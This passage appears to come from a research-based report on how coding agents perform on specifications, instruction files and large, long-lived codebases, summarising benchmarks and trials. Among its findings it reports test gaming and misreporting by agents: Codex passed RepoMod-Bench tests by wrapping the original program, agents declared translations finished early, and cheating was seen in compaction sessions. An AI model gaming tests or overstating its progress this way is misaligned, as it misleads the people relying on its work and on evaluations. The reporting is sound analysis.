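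That influence does harm when a file is out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu tested agents whose instructions no longer matched the code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of choices, according to the summary in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026). Agents also miss rules, especially in files that the harness does not load for them. The same paper cites a test in which agents opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder. Important rules should therefore be turned into automatic checks. The paper also reports that ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into such checks outside the model, raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) also distinguishes instructions that a model may ignore from mechanisms that it cannot bypass.

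### Giving the agent the structure

Another way to tell an agent more is to give it the program's structure and leave it to write only the working code. The benchmark *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on 58 open-source programs in five languages, averaging about 2,500 lines. A model wrote a specification of each program from its original code and tests. The agent then received either the specification and an empty folder, or the specification and a skeleton of the original, with its folders, files, configuration and public interfaces but not its working code. The researchers tried to build each result into a running program and tested its behaviour.

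| | Claude Code, specification only | Claude Code, with skeleton | Codex, specification only | Codex, with skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program built | 74.1% | 62.1% | 63.8% | 60.3% |
| Program built and passed every test | 22.4% | 31.0% | 20.7% | 29.3% |
| Cost of all 58 programs | $48.76 | $102.53 | $14.87 | $37.19 |

The skeleton raised the share of fully correct programs by 8.6 percentage points for each agent, or five more programs out of 58. It also more than doubled the cost, and fewer programs built because the agents had to fit their code to interfaces and dependencies they had not chosen. In Java, Claude Code built nine of the 11 programs from the specification but only three with the skeleton. Both agents produced more fully correct programs in Go and Python and fewer in Java. With so few programs and changes in both directions, chance could explain the overall gain.

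In a tighter comparison from the same paper, the two models wrote the same 1,891 functions both alone and as part of a whole file. When they wrote the whole file, the share of functions that passed all tests rose from 50.1% to 55.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 40.2% to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Relevant surrounding code seems to help more dependably than an outline.

PolyCodeEval cannot show how much worse agents do with a loose prompt, because even the agents without a skeleton had a specification that one model had derived from the finished program and other models had reviewed. Few vibe coders could write one as complete. Yet roughly four in five of the resulting programs failed at least one test or did not build. Those that built passed around 90% of their tests on average, so the typical program mostly worked. Newer models available by October 2026 might do better.

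### The case for staying loose

Writing a specification requires knowing what you want, and people often find that out by using something. Suppose the firm's staff try a rough expense tracker for a day and discover that they photograph receipts at the till and never type anything. The rule about half-filled forms was then wasted effort, and the specification left out what they really needed, which was for the tracker to read the amount from a photo. The rough version took one sentence to request. Acharya (2025), in *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices*, calls this approach "code first, refine later" and mentions a developer who got a web app running in a single sitting. That is one anecdote, but Inside IT, which otherwise argues for careful specifications, agrees that a prototype is now as quick to discard as to build.

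Vibe coders give similar reasons. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 articles, blog posts and forum threads and found that speed and accessibility were the main motives. *The Kitchen Loop* cites the review as finding that 62% of vibe coders named speed as their main motive and 68% described the result as "fast but flawed". Many skipped testing or asked the tool to check its own work. The review left out accounts by experienced developers who checked their code carefully, so it can't show how common these habits are among everyone who prompts loosely.

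Supporters of specifications accept part of this argument. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a specification-first framework, cites the view that using the method is a judgment call, since it helps with some problems and adds overhead to others. In line with this view, the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed used it mainly for new features. Specifications also take less time to write now that an agent can draft one in minutes, so a user can build a loose prototype first, then use what she learned to write a specification before the second build.

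Trying the program out works for choices that show on the screen. The staff would soon notice a missing photo button, but they might use the program for a month without learning whether deleted receipts still exist. Rebuilding can make this worse, because the same loose prompt may produce a program that handles deletion differently without any visible sign. Rebuilding also stops being easy once twelve people have entered a month of expenses, since the new version has to take over their data.

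## Why agents do worse as a codebase grows

Once people depend on a program, its owner has to change it instead of starting again, and most changes make it longer. After some years it has a history and conventions that nobody wrote down. Coding agents have done worse on such mature codebases than on small new programs, for at least six reasons. Better models reduce some of these problems but have little effect on others.

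One example illustrates all six. An online shop has a million lines of code and stores prices as decimals, such as 12.50. To get rid of rounding errors, its programmers ask a coding agent to change the code to store whole cents instead, so that 12.50 becomes 1250. Any part of the program that still expects decimals will then list a €12.50 T-shirt at €1,250.

### The code does not fit

At an assumed 10 tokens a line, the shop's million lines come to 10 million tokens. The leading models of early 2026 had context windows of about one million. Google had offered that size since February 2024, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI brought it to their flagship models two years later. The agent can therefore see at most a tenth of the shop's code at once, and in practice less, because the rest of the conversation also takes up space. Long requests can also cost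 more. Willison noted in March 2026 that OpenAI charged extra above 272,000 tokens and Google above 200,000, while Anthropic did not.

So the agent has to choose what to read. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) tested how much harm that alone does. The agent was given real bug reports from open-source projects and told exactly where to make its edits, and only its view of the code varied. On 70 tasks that involved several files, the agent fixed no more bugs with an outline of the rest of each file than with the rest left out. Trimming the context this way reduced the context used per fixed bug from 94,000 tokens to 19,000. But plain-English summaries of the code being repaired were enough to answer only 4 of 45 questions about how it behaved.

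An agent that knows where to work apparently doesn't need most of the codebase, at least for bug fixes of this kind. But Sam-Bodden told his agent where to work, and finding the right place is often the hard part in a large codebase. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) reports that agents translating whole programs did far worse on large programs than on small ones, even though they could open any file on demand.

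### Finding every place that has to change

Larger codebases tend to have more places that must be edited for a single change. Suppose a change to how prices are handled must be made everywhere prices appear, and an agent has a 95% chance of finding each place, independently of the others. If there are 3 places, it finds them all in 0.95³, or 86%, of cases. If there are 20, it finds them all in 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To find all 20 in 95% of cases, it would need a 99.7% chance of finding each one. The places also tend to be harder to recognise in a larger codebase. A search for "price" finds the product page but misses a warehouse report whose programmer called the same number "unit_value".

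*ContextBench* (2026) measures how much of the necessary code agents find. The researchers collected 1,136 bug fixes and feature requests from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, experienced developers worked back from the known solution to identify the code a person would need to see to write it. They then gave GPT-5 only that code and allowed it five attempts to solve the task. If it succeeded, a second developer removed any unnecessary code. If it failed, two more developers repeated the tracing. The average task needed about four files and 460 lines of code.

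The researchers then recorded all the code that agents opened and compared it with the marked code. The table shows the results for 500 of the tasks, where agents used a simple harness that lets the model search and read code with ordinary shell commands.

| Model | Needed files retrieved | Needed lines retrieved | Share of retrieved lines that were needed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 47% |
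| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 40% |

All four models missed more than a quarter of the files they needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the least irrelevant code and solved the fewest tasks, which suggests that missing needed code does more harm than reading irrelevant code. Four models are weak evidence, though, and GPT-5 retrieved slightly more of the needed lines than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but solved fewer tasks. Agents also opened relevant code and then failed to use it. By the benchmark's measure, 18% of the context GPT-5 retrieved was no longer in use by the final patch, compared with 44% for Devstral 2.

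More elaborate search tools did not clearly help. The researchers ran GPT-5 in four other harnesses, and the simple one usually struck a better balance between finding the needed code and avoiding the rest. They take this as a sign that the others are over-engineered. Yet Prometheus, a harness that maps how the parts of a repository connect, solved the most tasks, 51% against 47% for the simple harness. That difference is about 20 tasks in 500, too small to settle whether the elaborate tools are useful or over-engineered.

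These results also show where the arithmetic above is too pessimistic. If GPT-5 had found each of four files independently with a probability of 0.68, it would have found all four in about a fifth of the tasks, yet it solved nearly half. It probably missed files mostly in the hardest tasks, and some of the marked code may be useful without being essential. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult tasks that few agents had solved and that touched scattered files.

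The models date from 2025. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) reports results for three later ones, Qwen3.5-plus, GLM-5 and MiniMax 2.7, which found the right file a little over half the time and the right function about one time in six. None was among the strongest models of 2026, so these results show only that the problem persisted in some models.

### Long inputs and lost details

For each token it generates, a model computes how much weight to give every earlier token in its window, a calculation called attention. The more text the window holds, the more irrelevant lines draw weight away from the few that matter. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models and found that their results became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Older tests with code had similar results. In one, summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), nine models got substantially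 worse beyond 32,000 tokens, although their makers advertised windows of 128,000 to a million.

Models have since become much better at finding things in long inputs. In one demanding test, MRCR v2, a model must find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. At a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.1%, according to Anthropic's figures as reposted in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%. Anthropic chose which scores to publish, but the spread shows that models with context windows of the same size can differ greatly in how much of the window they can use.

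Models find one passage in a long input more easily than they reason with many. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the easy versions of the tasks, but every model's accuracy fell sharply on harder ones. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles needing more and more steps. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to about 16 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 up to about 12, after which Opus did roughly as well as guessing. The puzzles also got longer as they needed more steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, but even the longest fitted easily in the models' context windows.

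A long job also outgrows the context window, so the harness summarises the conversation, a step called compaction. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a model averaged 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on one set of coding tasks, though the token count probably includes the conversation again each time the harness resends it. An agent has to read more in a larger codebase, so the harness compacts the conversation more often. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

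*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests that warning by keeping the harness the same and forcing it to summarise at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The tasks took hours and included reproducing the code behind a research paper and rebuilding a command-line program from its behaviour. At the earliest setting, OpenAI's models summarised 15 to 28 times per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, scored about the same at every setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the earliest setting and about 0.60 when summaries came after 260,000 tokens or more.

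Although the scores stayed stable, the summaries lost the user's rules. The rebuilding task had three: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all, although the harness had instructed the model to keep the user's constraints. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule is not restored. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

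Salle and colleagues then studied 44 real sessions between users and Claude Code. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A language model judged which instructions had survived, and a second judge from another company counted somewhat more losses overall. Their explanation is that an agent can recover what it was building by re-reading its own files, whereas a prohibition exists only in the conversation. If the shop's programmers say at the start, "Don't touch the accounting export", the agent may well still be converting prices to cents after five summaries but have lost the rule about the export. The lost rules did not explain the cheating the researchers saw, because it began before the first summary.

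Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows, when a summary is written, what will matter later. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cut texts to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences that a model judged necessary for the current question. Accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than when sentences were deleted at random, but on later questions about the same text, the selection did no detectably better than random deletion. Agents can and do make up for this by going back to the source. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), an agent that worked without summaries spent about 11 of its 37 steps re-reading files, and the various ways of shortening its context added two to five more.

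### Rules that nobody wrote down

The shop's accountants keep a spreadsheet that reads prices straight from the database every month. It sits on their own computer, so an agent can't find it by searching the code, however large its context window. Agents may also not know the team's conventions, such as which helper function everyone uses to format prices, or the reasons for past decisions, such as why the refund page rounds differently from the rest. They can infer some conventions from existing code, but in the tests by Zhu and colleagues they seldom did so unless that code handled the same kind of record.

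Code review can reveal when an agent didn't know about existing code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, counted how often reviewers point to existing code that a pull request did not touch. In one case, an agent had edited a file and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", naming a function that already existed elsewhere in the project. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named such code, compared with the 1.1% to 1.4% expected by coincidence. The odds of a comment doing so rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a 6.5% share to about 8.6%. Most of the rise came between small repositories and those with about 3,000 files, and the data on larger ones are too imprecise to show whether it continues.

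Comments on people's pull requests in the same repositories showed almost the same rise. Farrag concludes that the evidence does not establish a robust difference between agents and humans, and suggests that the rise may occur simply because a larger repository contains more existing code for reviewers to mention. His program also misses more than half of the references it should count, and it can detect only things that have a name in the repository, so it would miss the accountants' spreadsheet.

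Agents may depend more on the particular project than people do. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compared how long pull requests took to resolve and found that the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for human ones. None of the project characteristics it measured accounts for the gap. Unwritten knowledge is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't test it.

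### Slow or missing feedback

An agent can correct only the mistakes that running the code reveals. If it needs ten attempts at the price change and the tests take 30 seconds, it spends five minutes waiting. If the shop takes an hour to build, ten attempts take ten hours, and the agent or its user may skip some. If the refund page has no tests, the agent gets no signal when it breaks refunds.

Old code can be hard to run at all. To test agents on 3,181 past speed improvements to scientific Python projects, Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *FormulaCode*, had an agent write and repeatedly revise an installation script for each. They got a working build for 1,232 of them, or 39%. A company's current code should be easier to build, since these were old snapshots, some from as early as 2017. The results also suggest that feedback helps agents only so much. The finished tasks came with an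 average of 265 speed measurements each, but the 2025 models tested still did worse than human experts, particularly when an improvement spanned more than one function.

The effect of missing tests is clearer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Only 11% included a speed test. The study measured 30 of the merged requests and found that 18 delivered the promised speedup, 3 delivered less, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. In the shop, such a change might make the refund on a discounted item one cent too high.

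Tests also give little information about why something failed. Law, in *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, argues that agents usually work from source code, logs and documentation, which describe what a program should do but not necessarily what it did, so they guess at causes. He proposes giving them a record of the run. His company sells debugging tools, and he gives no source for his survey figures, but his argument does not depend on those figures. None of these experiments varies the build time or the number of tests while keeping everything else the same, so it is unknown how much of the decline on large codebases comes from poor feedback.

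### Errors add up

If each change has a 2% chance of causing a regression, the chance that none has occurred is about 50% after 34 changes and 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) after 100. A large codebase has been through many changes, and any regression that no test catches stays in the code, where later work builds on it.

Something similar happens within a single task. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine models follow a hidden chain in which each step revealed the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with two or four steps, in 67% of cases with eight and in 27% with sixteen. On his other tasks, shortening the context made the decline steeper, which suggests that the number of steps caused it, not the amount of text. However, the tasks are artificial and the models old. At such error rates, 2026 models could not reach the many-hour time horizons that METR measured for them unless they noticed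 and repaired many of their own mistakes. Coding agents often can, because failing tests reveal mistakes, but they don't learn of regressions in untested code and so can't repair them.

Agents also imitate existing code, including their own. If the shop's first agent-written page stores prices as decimals, later pages probably will too. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs and scored the code for verbosity (redundant or duplicated code) and erosion (complexity building up in a few overgrown functions). Verbosity grew about seven times as fast per step as in the histories of 473 human-run Python projects, and erosion about five times as fast. A benchmark step may well contain more work than an ordinary saved change in those projects, which would exaggerate the difference.

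Messy code does not necessarily make an agent fail its next task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, the same 33 tasks on clean and messy versions of the same programs. The agent solved as many tasks on the messy versions as on the clean ones, but on the clean ones it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and reopened files about a third less often. This counts against Fowler's view that unread code soon becomes too disorganised even for a model, though the study tested only single tasks, not a hundred changes in a row.

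### What better models can fix

| Cause | A better model | A larger window | A human newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code does not fit | No direct help | Helps, at a price | Has the same problem |
| Finding every place | Helps a lot | Helps a little | Has the same problem |
| Long inputs and summaries | Helps a lot | Fewer summaries, but longer inputs | Forgets too, but keeps memories between tasks |
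| Unwritten rules | Helps only where the code gives a clue | No help | Has the same problem, but can ask |
| Slow or missing feedback | Fewer attempts, same wait | No help | Has the same problem |
| Errors add up | Fewer errors per change | No help | Has the same problem, at a slower pace |

The best evidence that stronger models are better at reading and searching code comes from *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested agents on projects of about 10,000 to 4 million lines, asking whether a known security flaw in an outside package affected each project. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the largest projects well, while the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro got noticeably worse as projects grew. Shi and colleagues conclude that size is not the main obstacle for strong agents, although the agents' explanations of why a project was safe became less stable in larger projects.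 The task only requires reading, and an agent that has to change those projects still has to deal with the untested code and the spreadsheet.

Better models may not reduce the total number of regressions either. Suppose a new model cuts the chance of a regression from 2% to 0.5% per change, but the shop's programmers trust it more and merge 400 changes in the time they used to merge 100. The chance that none of those changes causes a regression is still about 13%.

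A new employee at the shop would struggle with most of the same things. At 300 lines an hour, she would need nearly two working years to read the whole codebase. She doesn't know about the accountants' spreadsheet, she waits an hour for the same build, and she can break refunds as easily as an agent can. Farrag found that reviewers' pointers increased with repository size in almost the same way for project members and outsiders, so even insiders seem to need them. But she can ask a colleague who has been there for ten years, and she will remember the answer. An agent starts its next session with only what is in the repository and its instruction files, and if nobody has mentioned the spreadsheet there, the agent will break it again.

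## How agents score on large and long-lived code

Most tests show agents doing worse as code grows, but the result depends heavily on how each test measures size. Scores fall most when the agent has to write more code for a larger program. In the one test where the agent only has to read code, the strongest models keep their scores in projects of up to 1.9 million lines.

### Writing a whole program again

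In February 2026, researchers at the company Modelcode AI published *RepoMod-Bench*, which tests how well agents translate programs from one programming language to another. The agent receives the complete source of an open-source program and an empty folder, and has to reproduce the program in the new language, for example by turning a C++ task manager into Rust. The 21 original programs range from 14 to 211,000 lines. Users operate all of them through typed commands or web requests, so the same tests work on the original and the translation. The agent never sees the 11,616 tests.

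The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source harness OpenCode with each of the two models. Each agent tried each program once, with a four-hour limit. On average, the agents passed 91.3% of the tests for programs under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for programs between 10,000 and 50,000 lines, and 15.3% for larger ones. The table gives these averages for each agent, calculated from the results for each program.

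| Lines in the original | Programs | Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | OpenCode, Opus 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | OpenCode, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 100% | 99% | 67% | 100% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 6 | 79% | 57% | 65% | 67% |
| About 50,000 or more | 12 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 17% |

All four agents did far worse on the large programs, so the pattern doesn't depend on one model or harness. The exact figures are less reliable. The top row covers only three programs, and Codex's 67% is due to a zero on one program. A single error can also fail most of a program's tests. OpenCode with Opus 4.5 translated a code-counting tool almost completely but miscounted lines by one, which failed 96% of the tests. The benchmark has no programs between about 22,000 and 50,000 lines, so it can't show where the drop begins. Above 50,000 lines, size explains much less of the difference in scores. The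 two agents running Opus 4.5 passed about half the tests for a 147,000-line JSON processor but about a tenth for a 55,000-line task manager.

On large programs, the agents consistently stopped early. Codex wrote 1,059 lines to replace a 122,000-line website generator, and agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of the task manager's 52 or more commands. The average run took between 16 and 39 minutes, depending on the agent, so they had plenty of time left. Scores collapsed partly because agents declared the job finished too early, and a harness that sent them back to work might have raised the scores. That would probably have helped less with the 211,000-line calculator, which needs a symbolic mathematics engine that no agent built.

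The researchers also had to forbid shortcuts. In an early trial, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but for five of the ten programs it wrote a wrapper that ran the original program.

Those models date from late 2025, but a benchmark from October 2026 shows a similar decline with newer ones. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, took 522 popular Python packages, removed the code and had 13 models rebuild each package from its public interface, the functions and classes that other programs use. The models ran their code after each attempt and had up to five attempts per module (usually one Python file). The package's own tests then determined the score:

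```text
          tests passed by the rebuilt package − tests passed by an empty package
score  =  ----------------------------------------------------------------------
          tests passed by the original        − tests passed by an empty package
```

If the original passes 210 tests and an empty package passes 10, a rebuilt package that passes 60 scores 50/200, or 0.25. The score subtracts the empty package's 10 passes because some tests pass even when the code is missing.

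The researchers measure a package's size in this benchmark by adding twice the base-10 logarithm of its number of modules to the base-10 logarithm of its number of tests. They then divide the packages into five bands by size. A package with 10 modules and 100 tests has a size of 2 + 2 = 4, which puts it in the second band. One with 100 modules and 1,000 tests has a size of 4 + 3 = 7, which puts it in the fifth.

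| Average modules per package in the band | 6 | 19 | 32 | 71 | 119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of 13 models | 0.393 | 0.236 | 0.146 | 0.086 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.525 | 0.382 | 0.274 | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.260 | 0.194 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.465 | 0.294 | 0.199 | 0.107 | 0.042 |

The mean score declines steadily, dropping by about 40% from one band to the next and by more than half at the last step. Better models start with higher scores and lose less, but GPT-5.6-terra, the best of the 13 models, still scored zero on 41% of all packages and fully matched the original on 8.8%.

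Jin and colleagues built the benchmark to show the value of their own method, which assembles packages from a library of reusable components, so low scores for ordinary agents help their case. But Claude Code and OpenHands, which others developed, scored within about 0.01 of the researchers' own agent loop when running the same models. The method raised GPT-5.6-terra's score on the largest packages from 0.129 to 0.338, or to 0.221 when the library contained nothing from the package's own repository. Even with the full library, scores on the largest packages were only half those on the smallest.

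Other benchmarks of this kind provide scores but no trend. Jin and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass rate of 54.7% on RepoZero, which has agents rebuild Python repositories in JavaScript. On a version that stays in Python, their own loop reached 53.8% with GPT-5.6-terra. Both figures are averages over the whole benchmark. NL2Repo-Bench, from December 2025, has agents generate a repository from a plain-language description.

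In all these tests, a larger program means more code to write in one go. That matters to someone who wants an agent to replace an old system, but a team with a million lines of code mostly asks for changes to a program that already works.

### Extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* comes closer to that situation, although its programs start from nothing. In each of its 36 problems, an agent writes a small program and then extends it in several steps, with 196 steps across all the problems. In one problem, the agent first writes a code search tool for Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into the core of the tool has to rewrite that core at the second step.

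At each step, the agent sees only the new requirements and its code from the previous steps, not the earlier conversation or the tests. Size here means the number of steps a program has been through, which ranges from three to eight. The researchers tested 15 models, using the maker's harness where there was one, and gave each model up to two hours.

No agent passed every test on any of the 36 problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the steps. Each step repeats the tests from earlier steps, so one early mistake can make all the later steps fail. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the steps. It passed 66.8% when only the core tests were counted, which cover behaviour that the requirements state explicitly. Across models, the share of steps that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of a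 step rose 2.2 times.

Neither quality measure depends on whether the code works. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and loop. A function's mass is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines, and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

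Suppose a program has ten functions, each with 4 paths and 25 lines, and one function with 30 paths and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, for a total of 200, and the large one has a mass of 30 × √100 = 300. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 300/500, or 0.6. Most of the complexity is in that function, where a later change is most likely to go wrong. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps because the model added a pair of nearly identical branches for each new option.

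For comparison, the researchers measured 473 human-run Python projects, from hobby projects to frameworks with two million lines.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' programs, all steps | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 473 human-run projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Of these, projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Of these, projects with 10,000 stars or more | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. The most popular projects, measured by stars (a rough count of the people who have bookmarked a project), were hardly messier than the hobby ones, so human teams seem able to keep code in order as a project grows.

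The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, because the researchers drew the 137 patterns partly from wasteful code they had seen agents write, which would raise the agents' scores. But the patterns explain little of the growth, since their density rose by only 0.3% over the course of a problem, while duplication rose by 96%. The comparison is also uneven because many of the agents' programs are command-line tools, which tend to collect complexity in the function that reads the options, whereas the human projects include libraries and frameworks.

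With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with such a prompt, the code generally still got worse at each step, although GPT-5.4's improved.

### Working inside other people's projects

The effect of size is less clear when agents work on established projects, where other people wrote the code. FormulaCode, Sehgal and colleagues' benchmark of speed improvements, contains 957 tasks from 70 scientific Python projects such as pandas and SciPy. They ran agents on 108 of the tasks, using four 2025 models in two harnesses. The score is the geometric mean, across speed measurements, of the old running time divided by the new one. The human experts who originally made the improvements scored 1.104, meaning that the old code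 took about 10% longer, while the agents scored between 1.035 and 1.099.

The best agent average is close to the human one, but it depends on large gains in a few easy tasks. When Sehgal and colleagues compared each agent with the expert measurement by measurement, all seven combinations of model and harness did worse. Agents were generally weak beyond single functions. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, which did best on whole modules.

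The paper's title refers to large codebases, but the researchers compared projects by popularity, not by lines of code. The agents did worst in projects with about 6,400 to 10,300 stars and came close to the experts in the most popular fifth of projects. If popular projects tend to be larger, which seems likely, these results don't show a steady decline with size. The tasks were small even in large projects, with experts editing an average of 38 lines in about four files per change.

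The best evidence that agents don't always score worse on larger projects comes from VEX-Bench, which tests whether they can tell if a security flaw affects a project. Shi and colleagues sorted its 75 cases by the number of lines in the project and calculated F1 scores for overlapping groups of 25, from about 44,000 lines to 1.9 million. An F1 score is high only if the agent catches most of the affected projects and raises few false alarms. On the largest projects, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5%, slightly above their averages for all the cases. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.2% in the smallest group to 71.0% in the largest.

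GPT-5.5 used about 700,000 tokens per case. Reading all 273,000 lines of the median project would take about 2.7 million, at 10 tokens a line. The agent evidently didn't need to read most of the project, because it could search for the places that used the package. The benchmark is small, though. Only 22 of the 75 projects were really affected, so a group of 25 has about seven affected projects, and one more miss could move the score by several points.

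The agents also had to classify why a project was safe, for example because it never runs the vulnerable function or because its settings prevent the attack. Scores on this task were lower and varied more, especially in large projects, and only GPT-5.5 averaged above 70% across the categories. Some answers counted as errors may be valid. Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 gave the settings as the reason but the label was unreachable code, and found both reasons defensible in four.

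SWE-bench is the best-known test of coding agents, but it doesn't measure how codebase size affects their scores. Its Verified version has 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects, which people checked for quality, and the agent has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In October 2023, GPT-4 solved 1.74% of the tasks in the original benchmark. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% of Verified, according to Michels and colleagues. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart.

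Those scores overstate what agents can do. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified results in February 2026 after examining 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently over 64 runs. It found serious faults in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. It also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text, so all of them had seen part of the benchmark in training. Later scores fit this finding. A model that solves 95% of Verified fails only 25 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of the faulty ones. Some faulty problems can still be solved, but passing so many is easier for a model that remembers the answers. Weak tests also let some wrong fixes count as solved.

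SWE-bench Pro was meant to be harder to memorise. Its 1,865 tasks span several languages and come from both private company code and open-source code under the GPL, a licence that may discourage companies from training on the code. Michels and colleagues report, using the model makers' own figures, that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. When Scale, the company behind Pro, ran models itself on the public tasks, the best scored roughly 59% to 61%, but it had not yet tested the newest models.

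OpenAI later withdrew its support for Pro as well. Pro showed that scores drop when tasks are less familiar, but it can't show how much of the drop is due to the size or age of the code, because the languages, projects and chance of memorisation also changed.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

Benchmarks measure agents working alone, but a 2025 METR trial measured how AI tools affect people working on mature code. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they already maintained, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

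METR's trial had only 16 participants and used tools that predate Claude Opus 4.5, whose release Fowler treats as the turning point for agentic coding. But random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than a survey, and its results suggest that developers' own estimates of their speed are unreliable. The trial is evidence about mature projects rather than about size itself, since METR did not compare large projects with small ones.

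METR collected that data between February and June 2025 and began a follow-up in August with more developers and newer tools, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), a repost of METR's announcement. The follow-up had 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) now estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

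The estimate for the original group went from tasks taking 19% longer in the first trial to 18% less time in the second, so Michels and colleagues are wrong to describe it as essentially unchanged.

Selection probably makes the second result too low. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI, and others withheld certain tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the other five. The true saving is 25%. If she withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, because she doesn't want to risk doing them by hand, the experiment includes only two of those tasks among seven, and the measured saving is 14%. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

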